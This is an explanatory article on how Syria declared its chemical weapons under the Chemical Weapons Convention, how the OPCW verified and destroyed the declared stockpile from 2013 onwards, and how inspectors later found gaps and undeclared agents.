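# Syria's Chemical Weapons Declarations and the Limits of Verification by Declaration

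## The Chemical Weapons Convention and how Syria came to join it

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, in September 2013, in the third year of its civil war. It declared its weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the Convention, and OPCW inspectors then verified the destruction of what it had declared. Chemical attacks continued, and investigators traced several of them to Syrian government forces. That government, under Bashar al-Assad, fell in December 2024. In May 2026, inspectors working with its successors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets that Syria had never declared. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the monthly report that reported the find, also confirms that none of the declared chemicals that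 left Syria in 2014 still exist. To understand how Syria could leave weapons out of its declaration, one has to know what the Convention requires of member states and inspectors.

### What the Convention bans

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* came into force in 1997. Under Article I, each member promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do any of these things. A member that has such weapons must destroy them and the plants that made them.

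The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons broadly. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a cylinder that an air force intends to drop on a town. Munitions designed to release toxic chemicals also count, even when empty, as does equipment made specifically for using such munitions.

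Because the Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, a state can't escape the ban by inventing an unlisted poison. But this definition also makes declarations harder to check. Inspectors can weigh and identify a chemical, but they have to infer what its owner meant to do with it.

The Convention also contains lists, called Schedules, that sort known chemicals for inspection. Schedule 1 covers the classic warfare agents, such as sarin and sulfur mustard, and some of their closest precursors.

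### What a new member must declare

A new member must submit its initial declaration within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for it. *Article III* requires the state to declare whether it has any chemical weapons, where they are and how many, and whether it has sent any to other countries or received any since 1 January 1946. The state must also list every chemical weapons production facility it has had since that date, and every site built or used primarily for developing the weapons, including laboratories and test ranges. It must give a general plan for destroying the weapons and production facilities. It may leave out weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 and that are still in the ground, or that it dumped at sea before 1985.

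Under *A. Declarations* in the treaty's Verification Annex, a state must describe its stockpile down to the individual bunker. For each storage site, it supplies coordinates and a diagram with the storage areas marked. For each chemical, it gives the scientific name, structural formula and total weight. For each type of filled munition, it lists the calibre, the number of items and the nominal weight of the fill. For empty munitions, it gives the number, the fill volume and the chemical they were meant to carry.

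The Convention has a separate rule for binary weapons, in which two less dangerous components combine to form the agent. The state calculates how many tonnes of agent the key component (the precursor that matters most to the agent's toxicity) would yield if all of it reacted, and the component counts as that much agent. Without this rule, a government with large stocks of nerve agent components could truthfully report that it held no nerve agent.

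"Production facility" also has a technical meaning: the equipment, and the building around it, for the last stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical, or another chemical that has weapons uses and hardly any peaceful ones. The definition includes plants that fill munitions but excludes plants able to make less than one tonne of chemical a year. A small laboratory may still have to be declared as a development site, but only if its work was "primarily" on chemical weapons, a word that gives considerable latitude to a government that wants to leave a laboratory out.

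For destruction, the Annex divides what a state has declared into three categories. The deadline for starting runs from the date the Convention takes effect for that state, and the deadline for finishing runs from 1997, when the Convention itself came into force:

| Category | What it covers | Ordinary deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, with their parts and components | Start within 2 years, finish within 10 |
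| 2 | Weapons based on any other chemicals, with their parts and components | Start within 1 year, finish within 5 |
| 3 | Unfilled munitions and devices, and equipment specifically designed for using chemical weapons | Start within 1 year, finish within 5 |

This timetable never applied to Syria, which joined after the ten-year period ended in 2007. A state that joins after that date must destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", and the OPCW's member states decide the order of destruction and how it is verified. This provision gave diplomats in 2013 the legal basis for a much faster schedule.

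### Accurate and complete

A declaration can accurately describe everything it lists and still be incomplete if it omits anything the Convention requires the state to list.

Suppose a state declares 500 shells at one depot. Inspectors count the shells, test their contents, seal the doors and find the declaration accurate. If the state has another 200 shells in a tunnel somewhere else, the inspectors would see exactly the same thing at the depot. To find the tunnel, they need evidence from outside the declaration, such as production records that show more agent than the state declared, a former employee who talks, a chemical trace in a place that should be clean, or the use of the hidden shells in an attack.

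According to the Annex, the purpose of inspecting declared weapons is to confirm "the accuracy of the relevant declarations". The methods it lists are counting, identifying and sealing, which work only at places the state has already named. A declaration that omits a depot can fairly be called inaccurate too, since Article III requires states to declare everything, but these methods would not reveal the omission. The OPCW uses both "accurate" and "complete" in its reports on Syria, and as of May 2026 its position was that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

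The Convention's drafters expected that some declarations would be incomplete. Under Article IV, a state that discovers more chemical weapons after its initial declaration must report, secure and destroy them. The rule does not distinguish between weapons the state overlooked and weapons it hid, so an honest government can easily correct the record, but a dishonest one can also admit to its weapons gradually, as inspectors find them.

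### Who declares, who checks and who judges

The state writes the declaration, and the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, check it. The other member states then decide whether the state has broken the Convention. *Article VIII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out this arrangement.

The Technical Secretariat consists of the inspectors and other staff under a Director-General, none of whom may take instructions from a government. When they have doubts about a state's compliance, they first try to resolve the matter with that state. If they can't, they must tell the Executive Council.

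Member states elect the 41 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. A decision of substance needs the votes of two thirds of all members, which is 28. The Council can ask a state to correct a problem by a set date, and it can refer the case to the Conference, where every member state has one vote. The Conference seeks consensus first and, failing that, decides by two thirds of those present and voting. In cases of "particular gravity and urgency", the Executive Council is to take the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

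This division means that inspectors cannot fill in the declaration themselves, however much they know, a limit that came up repeatedly over Syria. In November 2025, nearly a year after Assad's fall, the Director-General was still reminding the Council in a letter that the Convention separates the role of the declaring state from that of the Secretariat. The new government had inherited the duty to declare an arsenal that other people had built and concealed.

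### Routine and challenge inspections

Routine inspection gives inspectors strong powers, but only over the weapons and production facilities that a state has declared. As soon as the state submits its declaration, it must open these to inspectors, and from then on it may move the weapons only to a place of destruction. Inspectors can return, install instruments and watch the destruction.

Under *Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any location in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its point of entry into the country, and it cannot refuse the inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. To stop it, three quarters of all Council members,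 or 31 of 41, must find the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

Once a challenge inspection team arrives, the inspected state may protect sensitive installations unrelated to the Convention, and it may propose less than full access as a way to show compliance. A more serious limit is that the Secretariat cannot request a challenge inspection itself. Only a government can, and none did in Syria. A requesting government must act in its own name and provide the information behind its suspicion, and the Council may later examine whether it abused the right.

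### Ghouta and the agreement of September 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. French intelligence confirmed at least 281 deaths from video footage, while the US government put the toll at 1,429. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström collected environmental, chemical and medical samples. It concluded that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered the sarin (UN News, *'Clear and convincing' evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria*, 2013).

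The team's mandate was to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that Human Rights Watch said the rocket trajectories in the UN report pointed to a base of the Republican Guard, which Assad's brother commanded. The Syrian government blamed the rebels. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador to the UN, questioned some of the findings and asked Sellström about the quality of the weapons. According to one account quoted by the newspaper, they were professionally made. This suggests that they weren't improvised rebel rockets, but it doesn't prove who fired them.

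The United States and France held Assad responsible and threatened air strikes. Russia opposed any military action and blocked it in the Security Council. On 9 September, US Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria could avert the strikes by handing over its entire chemical arsenal within a week. The State Department said he had been speaking rhetorically. Within hours, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, proposed the idea to Syria, and Syria's foreign minister welcomed it.

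On 12 September Syria told the UN that it would apply the Convention provisionally, before the treaty formally bound it. It deposited its accession on 14 September, the same day that Kerry and Lavrov agreed a framework in Geneva. Churkin and his American counterpart, Samantha Power, sent the framework to the UN Secretary-General in *Letter dated 19 September 2013* (Churkin and Power, 2013). The United States and Russia expected a "comprehensive listing" of Syria's weapons and sites within a week, and Syria delivered one in five days.

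In the framework, the United States and Russia stated that they had reached "a shared assessment of the amount and type of chemical weapons involved". Syria's list could therefore be compared with an outside estimate as soon as it arrived, which is not possible for most declarations. An estimate of totals can expose a list that is far too short, but it is much less useful for detecting one that is roughly right and omits a few bombs or a workshop.

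Some observers at the time were optimistic about Assad's motives. On the day of the framework, the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that the weapons had become "an enormous liability" to him, and that only their verifiable elimination could spare him the strikes. This seems right as an explanation of why he gave up a stockpile, but it is a weaker reason to expect that he would give up all of it. To hold off the strikes, he had to eliminate only the weapons he declared and those other governments already knew about, since they could not see any others.

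### The decision of 27 September 2013

The framework became law in two steps, both on 27 September. The OPCW's Executive Council went first, with the decision published as the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). It set these dates:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2013 | The Secretariat starts inspections in Syria |
| 4 October 2013 | Syria supplements its first list with every chemical and quantity, every munition type, filled and unfilled, and the coordinates of every site |
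| 27 October 2013 | Syria submits its full Article III declaration; the Secretariat finishes inspecting every facility on the supplemented list |
| 1 November 2013 | Syria finishes destroying its production, mixing and filling equipment |
| 15 November 2013 | The Council settles the detailed requirements and intermediate milestones |
| 30 June 2014 | Syria finishes eliminating all chemical weapons material and equipment |

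The Convention took formal effect for Syria on 14 October, so its declaration would ordinarily have been due on 13 November. The Council brought this deadline forward by 17 days. The time allowed for destruction was cut by an even larger proportion. The Convention's original members had ten years to destroy their Category 1 weapons, while Syria had nine months and was in the middle of a war.

The Council also created a right of inspection that is not in the Convention. The Secretariat was to inspect "as soon as possible" any other site that a State Party (a member of the Convention) identified as having been involved in the Syrian chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General deemed the inspection unwarranted or the parties resolved the matter through "consultations and cooperation".

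In some ways this was easier to use than a challenge inspection. The Council had no vote on it, and a government that knew of a site had only to name it, without lodging a formal challenge. The Secretariat also had to pass Syria's submissions to all member states within five days, under the OPCW's confidentiality rules, so a state with good intelligence could compare Syria's list with its own and point out what was missing.

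The same lines contain two weaknesses. Someone outside the OPCW had to know about the site and be willing to say so, which could reveal how they knew. Syria could also use the "consultations" to avoid a visit, or at least delay one.

It is less clear whether inspectors could choose an undeclared site on their own initiative. Elsewhere in the decision, the Council obliged Syria to give OPCW personnel the "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites", which on its face did not require another government to identify a site first. Yet the only undeclared sites the Council instructed the Secretariat to visit were those a member state had named, so Syria's duty to grant access was broader than the Secretariat's duty to inspect. The Council added that the whole decision set no precedent.

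### Resolution 2118

A few hours later the UN Security Council voted unanimously for *Resolution 2118* (2013), which made the OPCW decision binding on Syria under the UN Charter as well. The resolution forbade Syria to use, produce or retain chemical weapons, so keeping even one undeclared bomb would violate both the Convention and an order of the Security Council. It also gave inspectors the right to speak to any individual they had grounds to think important. Because the Convention forbids members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, the Security Council authorised other countries to acquire, transport and destroy Syria's weapons.

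The resolution provided for no automatic penalties. The Security Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII", the part of the Charter that covers sanctions and military force, in the event of non-compliance or of any use of chemical weapons "by anyone" in Syria. But it named no measures, and imposing any would take a new resolution, which Russia could veto. Lavrov said openly that the text allowed no automatic use of force, and two Republican senators, John McCain and Lindsey Graham, complained that it merely put off the question of enforcement. Kerry promised that there would be consequences if Syria failed to act. When the Council adopted the resolution, Syria's first list was already eight days old, and the inspectors had four days to get to Damascus and start checking it.

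## Checking and destroying what Syria declared, 2013–2018

On 1 October 2013, the Executive Council's deadline, a team of 19 people from the Technical Secretariat arrived in Syria. At Syria's request, some of them began by helping its officials prepare the declaration that their colleagues would then check. Trapp (2015), an outside consultant commissioned by the OPCW to review the mission, describes this as ordinary technical assistance in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*. A government new to the Convention's forms probably needed the help. But the Secretariat could only advise on what Syria had to declare and how to set it out, and the facts had to come from Syria.

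From 16 October the inspectors worked within the OPCW-UN Joint Mission, led by the Dutch diplomat Sigrid Kaag. The OPCW did the technical work, while the UN provided security, transport and medical support and assessed whether each site was safe to visit.

### The declared stockpile

Syria sent its first list on 19 September, added to it on 4 October and submitted its formal initial declaration on 23 October, four days before the deadline. The declaration is confidential, but the OPCW published the totals in its first monthly report. Syria had listed about 1,000 tonnes of Category 1 chemical weapons, about 290 tonnes of Category 2 and about 1,230 unfilled munitions. Most of Category 1 consisted of precursors for binary weapons. The only ready-to-use agent was about 20 tonnes of sulfur mustard, according to Chemistry World's *Mustard gas and sarin precursors broken down on US navy ship*.

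Syria also declared two cylinders as abandoned weapons, saying they were not its own. OPCW experts took samples from them in June 2014, and the analysis identified sarin. The OPCW treated the cylinders as abandoned weapons and did not count them in Syria's stockpile.

Syria at first appeared honest about the size of its arsenal. The United States and Russia had estimated it at about 1,000 tonnes, and The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* noted that Syria had declared a third more than anyone had assumed. The number of sites was less reassuring. Defense One's *How Many Chemical Weapons Sites Does Syria Have?* (2013) reported that US officials believed there were at least 45, while Syria had named 23. The officials said Syria might have consolidated its facilities or submitted an incomplete list. Inspecting the 23 sites could not show which explanation was right.

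Several other counts are in circulation, and they are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 41 facilities | 18 production and filling facilities, 8 mobile filling units, 12 storage facilities and 3 others |
| 23 sites | The places where Syria had those 41 facilities |
| 26, later 27, production facilities | The 18 production and filling facilities and 8 mobile units, plus a plant for the toxin ricin that Syria declared in July 2014 |
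| 26 declared locations | The places connected with chemical weapons that Syria had declared, as the OPCW counted them in 2026 |

The total of 41 was a corrected figure. Syria had accidentally counted one production facility twice in September, and one storage facility turned out to be empty, so Syria did not have to declare it.

The number 26 appears twice by coincidence. The OPCW does not explain how its figure of 26 locations relates to the original 23 sites, but later amendments probably account for the difference. According to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), Syria eventually added one production facility and four research and development facilities, some of which may have been at sites already declared.

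### Counting, sealing and disabling

By 22 October 2013 inspectors had visited 37 of the 41 facilities, and the OPCW reported that their findings "corroborated" what Syria had told it. Two weeks later they had reached 39 facilities at 21 of the 23 sites, Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü told the Executive Council (OPCW, *Director-General's Statement at the 34th Meeting of the Executive Council*, 2013).

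The other two sites were too dangerous to visit. Syria had declared both inactive and said that it had moved their contents elsewhere. Inspectors checked the moved items against Syria's disclosure and confirmed that everything listed was there, but they had only Syria's word that it had moved everything. Syrian authorities also contributed information to the UN's risk assessments. This is hard to avoid in a civil war, since the army knows where the front line is, but it gave the government some influence over where inspectors went.

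In November, as a partial workaround, the inspectors gave Syrian personnel sealed cameras with satellite positioning and told them what to film at one of the two sites. According to the OPCW, the Secretariat then authenticated the time and exact location of the images, which showed a long-abandoned building with heavy battle damage, as Syria had declared. This was much better evidence than a written assurance, although the cameras recorded only what the Syrian personnel pointed them at. The inspectors had to leave the last site for later.

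The checks at the depots had a larger gap. Inspectors normally sample declared chemicals to confirm their identity, but Trapp found that in Syria they postponed this until the chemicals had left the country. For the months that the stockpile remained in Syrian depots, inspectors had no laboratory analysis to confirm that the containers held what Syria had declared.

In the meantime they sealed the weapons and agents where they were. An OPCW spokesman, quoted by Naharnet, called the seals "tamper proof". An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has opened a container since the last visit.

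Syria next had to make its machinery for producing agents and filling munitions unusable, a step known as "functional destruction". The Council had ordered Syria to complete this by 1 November. Syrian workers cut up equipment with angle grinders and torches, crushed it with heavy vehicles or filled it with concrete while inspectors watched. They finished on time. In January 2014 the US ambassador to the OPCW, Robert Mikulak, complained that some of the damage was reversible. The buildings were still standing, and demolishing them would take years longer.

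Syria destroyed its unfilled bombs and warheads even faster. On 18 November it told the OPCW that it had destroyed them all, though inspectors had by then verified just over 60% of the destruction. Three days later it amended its declaration, raising the number of munitions from about 1,230 to about 1,260. On 6 December the OPCW-UN Joint Mission confirmed in its *Mission Update* (2013) that Syria had destroyed all the declared unfilled munitions, eight weeks before the deadline.

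### Why the chemicals went abroad

The Convention makes a state responsible for destroying its own chemical weapons and paying for it. Syria said it could do neither. In the plan it submitted with its declaration, it cited its lack of resources and the difficulty of destroying chemicals during an armed conflict, and proposed that the work be done abroad. Üzümcü agreed that this was "the most viable option" for meeting the mid-2014 deadline.

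The case for shipping the chemicals out of Syria rather than destroying them there was strong. A destruction plant in Syria would have needed a secure site, trained staff and steady supplies for as long as it ran, and the chemicals would have stayed within reach of the army and of any rebels who captured the depot. According to Trapp, the mission's immediate aim was to prevent anyone from using these weapons in the war. Removal achieved this as soon as a ship sailed with the chemicals, even if destroying them took another year.

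It was less clear who would take the chemicals. Fox News reported that Norway declined to have them destroyed on its territory. The United States eventually offered to neutralise the most dangerous ones on a ship in international waters, so no country had to host that work. Commercial plants in several countries would take the rest.

The Executive Council approved the removal of Syria's chemicals on 15 November, in OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). Because a country that took in the chemicals might appear to have become a possessor of chemical weapons itself, the Council decided that Syria would remain their owner until they were destroyed, but would lose possession and control once they left its territory. Countries that helped would not take on a possessor's obligations.

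Other governments paid for the work. Thirty member states and the European Union contributed to two OPCW trust funds, and the fund for destruction alone had received just over €50 million by September 2015, excluding help in kind such as ships and naval escorts. Governments also faced political opposition from environmental groups around the Mediterranean, which objected to the plan to treat chemical weapons at sea. Trapp faults governments and the Secretariat for being slow to answer them.

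The greatest risk was in moving the chemicals by road from 12 storage sites to the port of Latakia through a country at war. Üzümcü reported in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (2013) that the United States supplied nearly 3,000 container drums along with satellite locators, Russia sent armoured trucks, and China provided surveillance cameras and ambulances. Syria was responsible for packing the chemicals and getting them safely to the ships. This made sense because it controlled the depots and the army, but it also let Syria control how quickly the chemicals were removed.

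### The road to Latakia

The Council wanted the mustard and the key precursors out of Syria by 31 December 2013 and almost everything else out by 5 February 2014. One exception was isopropanol, the second component of binary sarin, which Syria was to destroy at home because this common alcohol is easy to dispose of.

The first load reached Latakia on 7 January, a week after the first deadline. By the end of the month only about 4% of the priority chemicals had left the country. Syria blamed the fighting and asked for more protective equipment, including armoured jackets for the containers. Mikulak called these demands "without merit" and accused Syria of a "bargaining mentality". The Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov replied that Syria was acting in good faith.

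The evidence partly supports both accounts. Heavy fighting had closed the main road between Damascus and Homs in December, and Üzümcü had warned of delays. But Syria also brought its schedule forward when other governments pushed. On 14 February it proposed to finish at the end of May. OPCW planners countered with 31 March, and nine days later Syria offered 13 April. About half of the chemicals due for removal had gone by late March, and 92% by late April. The remaining 8% was at one depot that Syria said it could not reach. The twentieth and final load arrived at Latakia on 22 June, and a Danish ship took it aboard.

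The checks on this journey were more thorough than those in the depots. The Secretariat planned to use inspectors, remote monitoring, seals, tracking devices on the shipping containers and, where possible, weighing. Before loading at Latakia, inspectors screened a random selection of chemicals with portable Raman spectrometers, which identify a substance from the way it scatters laser light. The OPCW had never used them in the field before.

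Inspectors sometimes relied on remote monitoring and recorded data when they could not be present throughout an operation. Trapp still concluded that none of the material had been secretly diverted to other uses. He based this on records that could be compared with one another: the first inspections, reports of each movement, loading and unloading documents, and results from the destruction plants.

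His judgement deserves some weight, though the OPCW commissioned his report and reviewed it before he completed it. He also acknowledged that there had been neither the time nor the resources to review the technical methods comprehensively. The better reason to believe him is that the records overlap. To divert a large quantity of declared chemicals, Syria would have had to falsify the weights or paperwork at one stage without creating a mismatch at the next.

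### The Cape Ray and the commercial plants

On 2 July crews at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro began moving the mustard and the main sarin precursor from the Danish ship to the Cape Ray, an American cargo ship fitted out to destroy the chemicals on board. The precursor was methylphosphonyl difluoride, or DF, which forms sarin when mixed with isopropanol. The Cape Ray carried 581 tonnes of DF and 19.8 tonnes of mustard, according to OPCW (2014).

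Its two hydrolysis units mixed the chemicals with fresh water and reagents and then heated the mixture. MarineLink reported that this cut the chemicals' toxicity by at least 99.9%. The work ran from 9 July to 18 August.

Verification was strongest aboard the Cape Ray. OPCW's *U.S. Completes Destruction of Sarin Precursors from Syria on the Cape Ray* (2014) records that a team of inspectors lived on the ship and monitored the process continuously. Samples taken during destruction also allowed the chemical analysis that inspectors had put off in Syria. The OPCW kept samples from the Cape Ray and the other plants in its laboratory, and they later became evidence about sarin attacks.

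Neutralisation left large volumes of contaminated liquid that still needed disposal. The Council had asked only for "effective destruction" of these chemicals by 31 March 2014, which The Trench took to mean neutralisation without disposal of the liquid. Neutralising the 19.8 tonnes of mustard produced about 335 tonnes of waste, which a government plant in Germany disposed of. A commercial plant in Finland took the liquid from the DF. Both had finished by June 2015, according to OPCW's *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed* (2015).

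The other chemicals went directly to plants in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British incinerator at Ellesmere Port burned two more key precursors. By the end of September 2014, when the Joint Mission closed, 98% of the declared chemicals had been destroyed, including all those in Category 1.

The last 2% took another fifteen months. Most of the trouble came from hydrogen fluoride, an industrial chemical. It arrived in Texas in cylinders so badly corroded that the plant had to work out a new way to open and process them safely. The OPCW verified on 4 January 2016 that this work was finished.

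### Hangars and tunnels

Syria had to destroy its production buildings as well as the equipment inside them. The eight mobile units were easy to destroy, and by July 2014 Syria had destroyed 14 of its original 26 production facilities. The remaining twelve were seven aircraft hangars and five underground structures, and governments spent months negotiating over how to destroy them. Russian, American and Syrian experts met in The Hague in January 2014, and talks continued in Beirut and Moscow. The Council approved a plan only on 24 July, four months after the last deadline for destroying the buildings.

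Demolition started in December 2014. The planned method, chemical expansion, proved unsuitable for three of the hangars, so engineers switched to explosives and heavy machinery, and had to wait for the explosives to arrive. By July 2015, inspectors had verified the destruction of all five underground structures. The OPCW arranged for fibre-optic cables and remote monitoring equipment at four of them so it could tell whether anyone reopened the tunnels. By October 2015, one hangar remained, in an area too dangerous to enter.

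The OPCW verified the destruction of the last of the 27 declared production facilities on 12 July 2018. The whole timetable compares with the results as follows:

| Task | Deadline | Completed or verified |
|---|---|---|
| Disable production and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | 1 November 2013 |
| Destroy unfilled munitions | 31 January 2014 | December 2013 |
| Remove mustard and key precursors from Syria | 31 December 2013 | June 2014 |
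| Remove the other chemicals, except isopropanol | 5 February 2014 | June 2014 |
| Neutralise mustard and key precursors | 31 March 2014 | August 2014 |
| Destroy the other chemicals | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |
| Destroy production facilities | December 2013 to March 2014, depending on type | July 2018 |

Missing these dates by months or even years matters less because the most dangerous declared chemicals were out of Syria within nine months of the agreement.

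### What the OPCW certified

The OPCW limited its formal findings to what Syria had declared. In October 2013, Rappler reported, it was satisfied that the Joint Mission had seen the destruction of "all of Syria's declared critical production and mixing/filling equipment". In January 2016 it announced, in a statement quoted by NDTV: "This completes destruction of all chemical weapons declared by the Syrian Arab Republic."

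Both sentences cover only what Syria had declared, and so do the percentages in the monthly reports. When the OPCW reported that 98% of the chemicals were gone, it meant 98% of the amount on Syria's list. The OPCW never certified that the list was complete. In its 2023 account of the operation, the OPCW confirmed that inspectors had verified the destruction of everything declared in Categories 1 and 2, but it still declined to accept the declaration as accurate and complete.

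But even the organisations running the operation sometimes left out the word "declared". In August 2014 Üzümcü described the Cape Ray's cargo as the most dangerous chemicals in "Syria's arsenal". The Joint Mission's closing notice credits it with overseeing the "timely elimination of the Syrian chemical weapons programme". That was its assignment, but no one had verified that the whole programme had been eliminated. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's spokesman was more precise, referring to "declared chemical weapons material" in OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *UN chief welcomes destruction of Syrian chemical weapons aboard U.S. vessel* (2014), although the page's title omits "declared". Newspapers shortened the claim further. An Associated Press story about the ship ran in Washington Examiner's *Watchdog* (2014) under a headline saying that Syria's chemical weapons had been destroyed.

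Horner's *Syrian Chemicals Destroyed on U.S. Ship* reported that President Barack Obama announced on 18 August 2014 that the Cape Ray had finished its work. Obama's written statement referred to Syria's declared stockpile and acknowledged that serious questions remained about omissions from the declaration. Kerry had been less careful a month earlier, when he told NBC that the deal had got all of the chemical weapons out of Syria. That was roughly true of the declared chemicals, the last of which had sailed in June. But by then several member states had questioned the declaration, and the Secretariat had sent a team to Damascus to test it.

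In January 2017 Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, told NPR that diplomacy had led Syria to give up its chemical weapons stockpile voluntarily and verifiably. Earlier in the same answer she had referred only to the known weapons, which was a defensible claim. The broader claim was not defensible, because investigators had already attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian forces and the OPCW still did not accept Syria's declaration as complete. On 4 April 2017, Syrian forces used sarin.

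## Looking for what Syria left out, 2014–2024

In April 2014, three years before that attack, several member states told the Executive Council they were worried that Syria's declaration was incomplete and inaccurate. Syria was still moving chemicals to Latakia at the time. On 11 April Üzümcü announced that he would send experts to Damascus to check. They became known as the Declaration Assessment Team, which worked on the declaration until June 2025.

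The team had the awkward job of judging a declaration it was also helping to improve. Trapp describes its first visit as part of an effort to "streamline and complete the data", and the Secretariat often spoke of helping Syria produce a better declaration. When the team found a gap or contradiction that Syria could not explain, the Secretariat recorded an "outstanding issue", which stayed open until the Secretariat accepted Syria's explanation. By the time Assad fell, the Secretariat had recorded 26 of these issues and closed seven.

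### Working without records

Syria's own records were the obvious place to look for omissions. A state that makes nerve agent by the tonne has to keep track of raw materials, batches and deliveries, if only for the safety of its staff. But Syria told the team that in many cases the original documents did not exist or that it could not obtain them. In 2023, the OPCW called this a "significant impediment".

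Some of this may have been true, since a secret programme could easily lose or burn its files during a civil war. But Syria produced new documents in April 2019, five years after the team's first visit. According to the OPCW's *Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic*, the Secretariat was still asking then for the reports officials had sent to their superiors.

The team and Syria agreed on other ways to get the missing information: technical meetings with Syrian experts, interviews with people who had worked in the programme, site visits and chemical sampling. Syrian officials attended all of these, including the interviews, and received copies of the recordings and laboratory results.

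The presence of government officials made the interviews weak evidence, because a chemist who described a hidden store in front of them would be taking a serious risk. Reuters' *How Syria continued to gas its people as the world looked on* (2017) also cited three people with direct knowledge who said that Syrian military officials had told witnesses to change their statements partway through. The most useful witnesses were unavailable anyway. In OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2016), Üzümcü complained that the Secretariat had no access to the programme's senior leaders and so could not understand its full scope.

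The team depended on Syria for access and security during site visits. Reuters reported that in spring 2015 a Syrian major general kept inspectors waiting in their car for about an hour outside a warehouse near Damascus, then showed them into an empty building. The Syrians said they had needed to get approval. The inspectors saw no reason why showing them an empty warehouse would require special approval, and they suspected that someone had emptied the building while they waited, but they could not prove it.

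The team could also visit undeclared locations, but only if it knew about them and Syria let it in. After Assad's fall, OPCW (2025) reported that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared ones may have been involved in chemical weapons work.

Sampling was the best of the four methods. Officials can coach a witness or lose a file, but removing every trace of a chemical from soil and equipment is much harder. The team sent its samples to OPCW-approved laboratories, so Syria had to answer results that did not depend on anyone's memory. However, a trace can identify an agent but can't establish how much of it there once was.

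### The material balance

To estimate quantities, inspectors use a material balance, which works like a bank reconciliation:

unaccounted for = made or acquired − used − destroyed − held

Neither Syria nor the OPCW has published a full balance for any Syrian agent, but some figures for sulfur mustard are public. Syria declared about 20 tonnes in 2013. It also told inspectors in 2014 and 2015 that it had used 70 tonnes for research, according to Reuters. If both statements were true, it had made at least 90 tonnes.

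The inspectors did not find Syria's claim to have used 70 tonnes for research "scientifically credible", since research would need only a fraction of that. The table calculates the balance twice, assuming both times that Syria made exactly 90 tonnes and destroyed none before 2013. The one tonne of research use in the last column is an invented figure, chosen only to show how rejecting Syria's claim changes the balance.

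| Sulfur mustard, tonnes | Accepting Syria's claim | Accepting 1 tonne of research use (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 90 | 90 |
| Used | 70 | 1 |
| Destroyed before 2013 | 0 | 0 |
| Held in 2013 | 20 | 20 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 69 |

The 20 tonnes that the Cape Ray's crew neutralised in 2014 are the same ones Syria held in 2013, so subtracting them from the balance again as "destroyed" would count them twice.

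The answer depends almost entirely on the amount listed as "used," which is also the easiest figure to fake. Inspectors can weigh what a state holds and watch what it destroys, but they cannot measure mustard that a laboratory used up ten years ago. Syria made a similar claim about 15 tonnes of nerve agent, which the inspectors found no more believable.

A gap in the balance doesn't prove that a stockpile exists. The state may have used the agent in attacks or dumped it without a record, or officials may have exaggerated production to please a minister. Iraq's unexplained balances before the 2003 invasion show the danger of assuming the worst. The method can also miss a small stockpile. A 2% error in a production record of 1,000 tonnes is 20 tonnes, enough for many attacks.

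The gaps in Syria's declaration were too large to be rounding errors. In 2016 the Secretariat said it could not verify how much Syria had destroyed or consumed before joining the Convention. By 2023 it put the unverified amount at several hundred tonnes of agents and precursors and several thousand large-calibre munitions. For comparison, Syria's entire declared stockpile was about 1,300 tonnes.

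### Traces of undeclared agents

In its initial declaration, Syria admitted to making or possessing four chemical warfare agents. After consultations with the team, it added a fifth. Samples then indicated possible work on five more, and Syria admitted to research on one of these. That left four unexplained in July 2016.

Some sample results confirmed what Syria had declared, but most revealed unexpected or undeclared chemicals. Üzümcü reported that many of Syria's explanations were "not scientifically or technically plausible", and that new accounts sometimes contradicted earlier ones. He doubted that more talks would achieve much unless Syria changed its approach.

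The OPCW has not officially named the undeclared chemicals, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical and biological security threats*. Reuters reported that they included traces of the nerve agent VX and hexamine, a chemical that can stabilise sarin.

In 2019, Syria acknowledged research on some of the agents that the team had detected in its 2016 samples. By 2023, it had declared research and development involving five previously undeclared agents.

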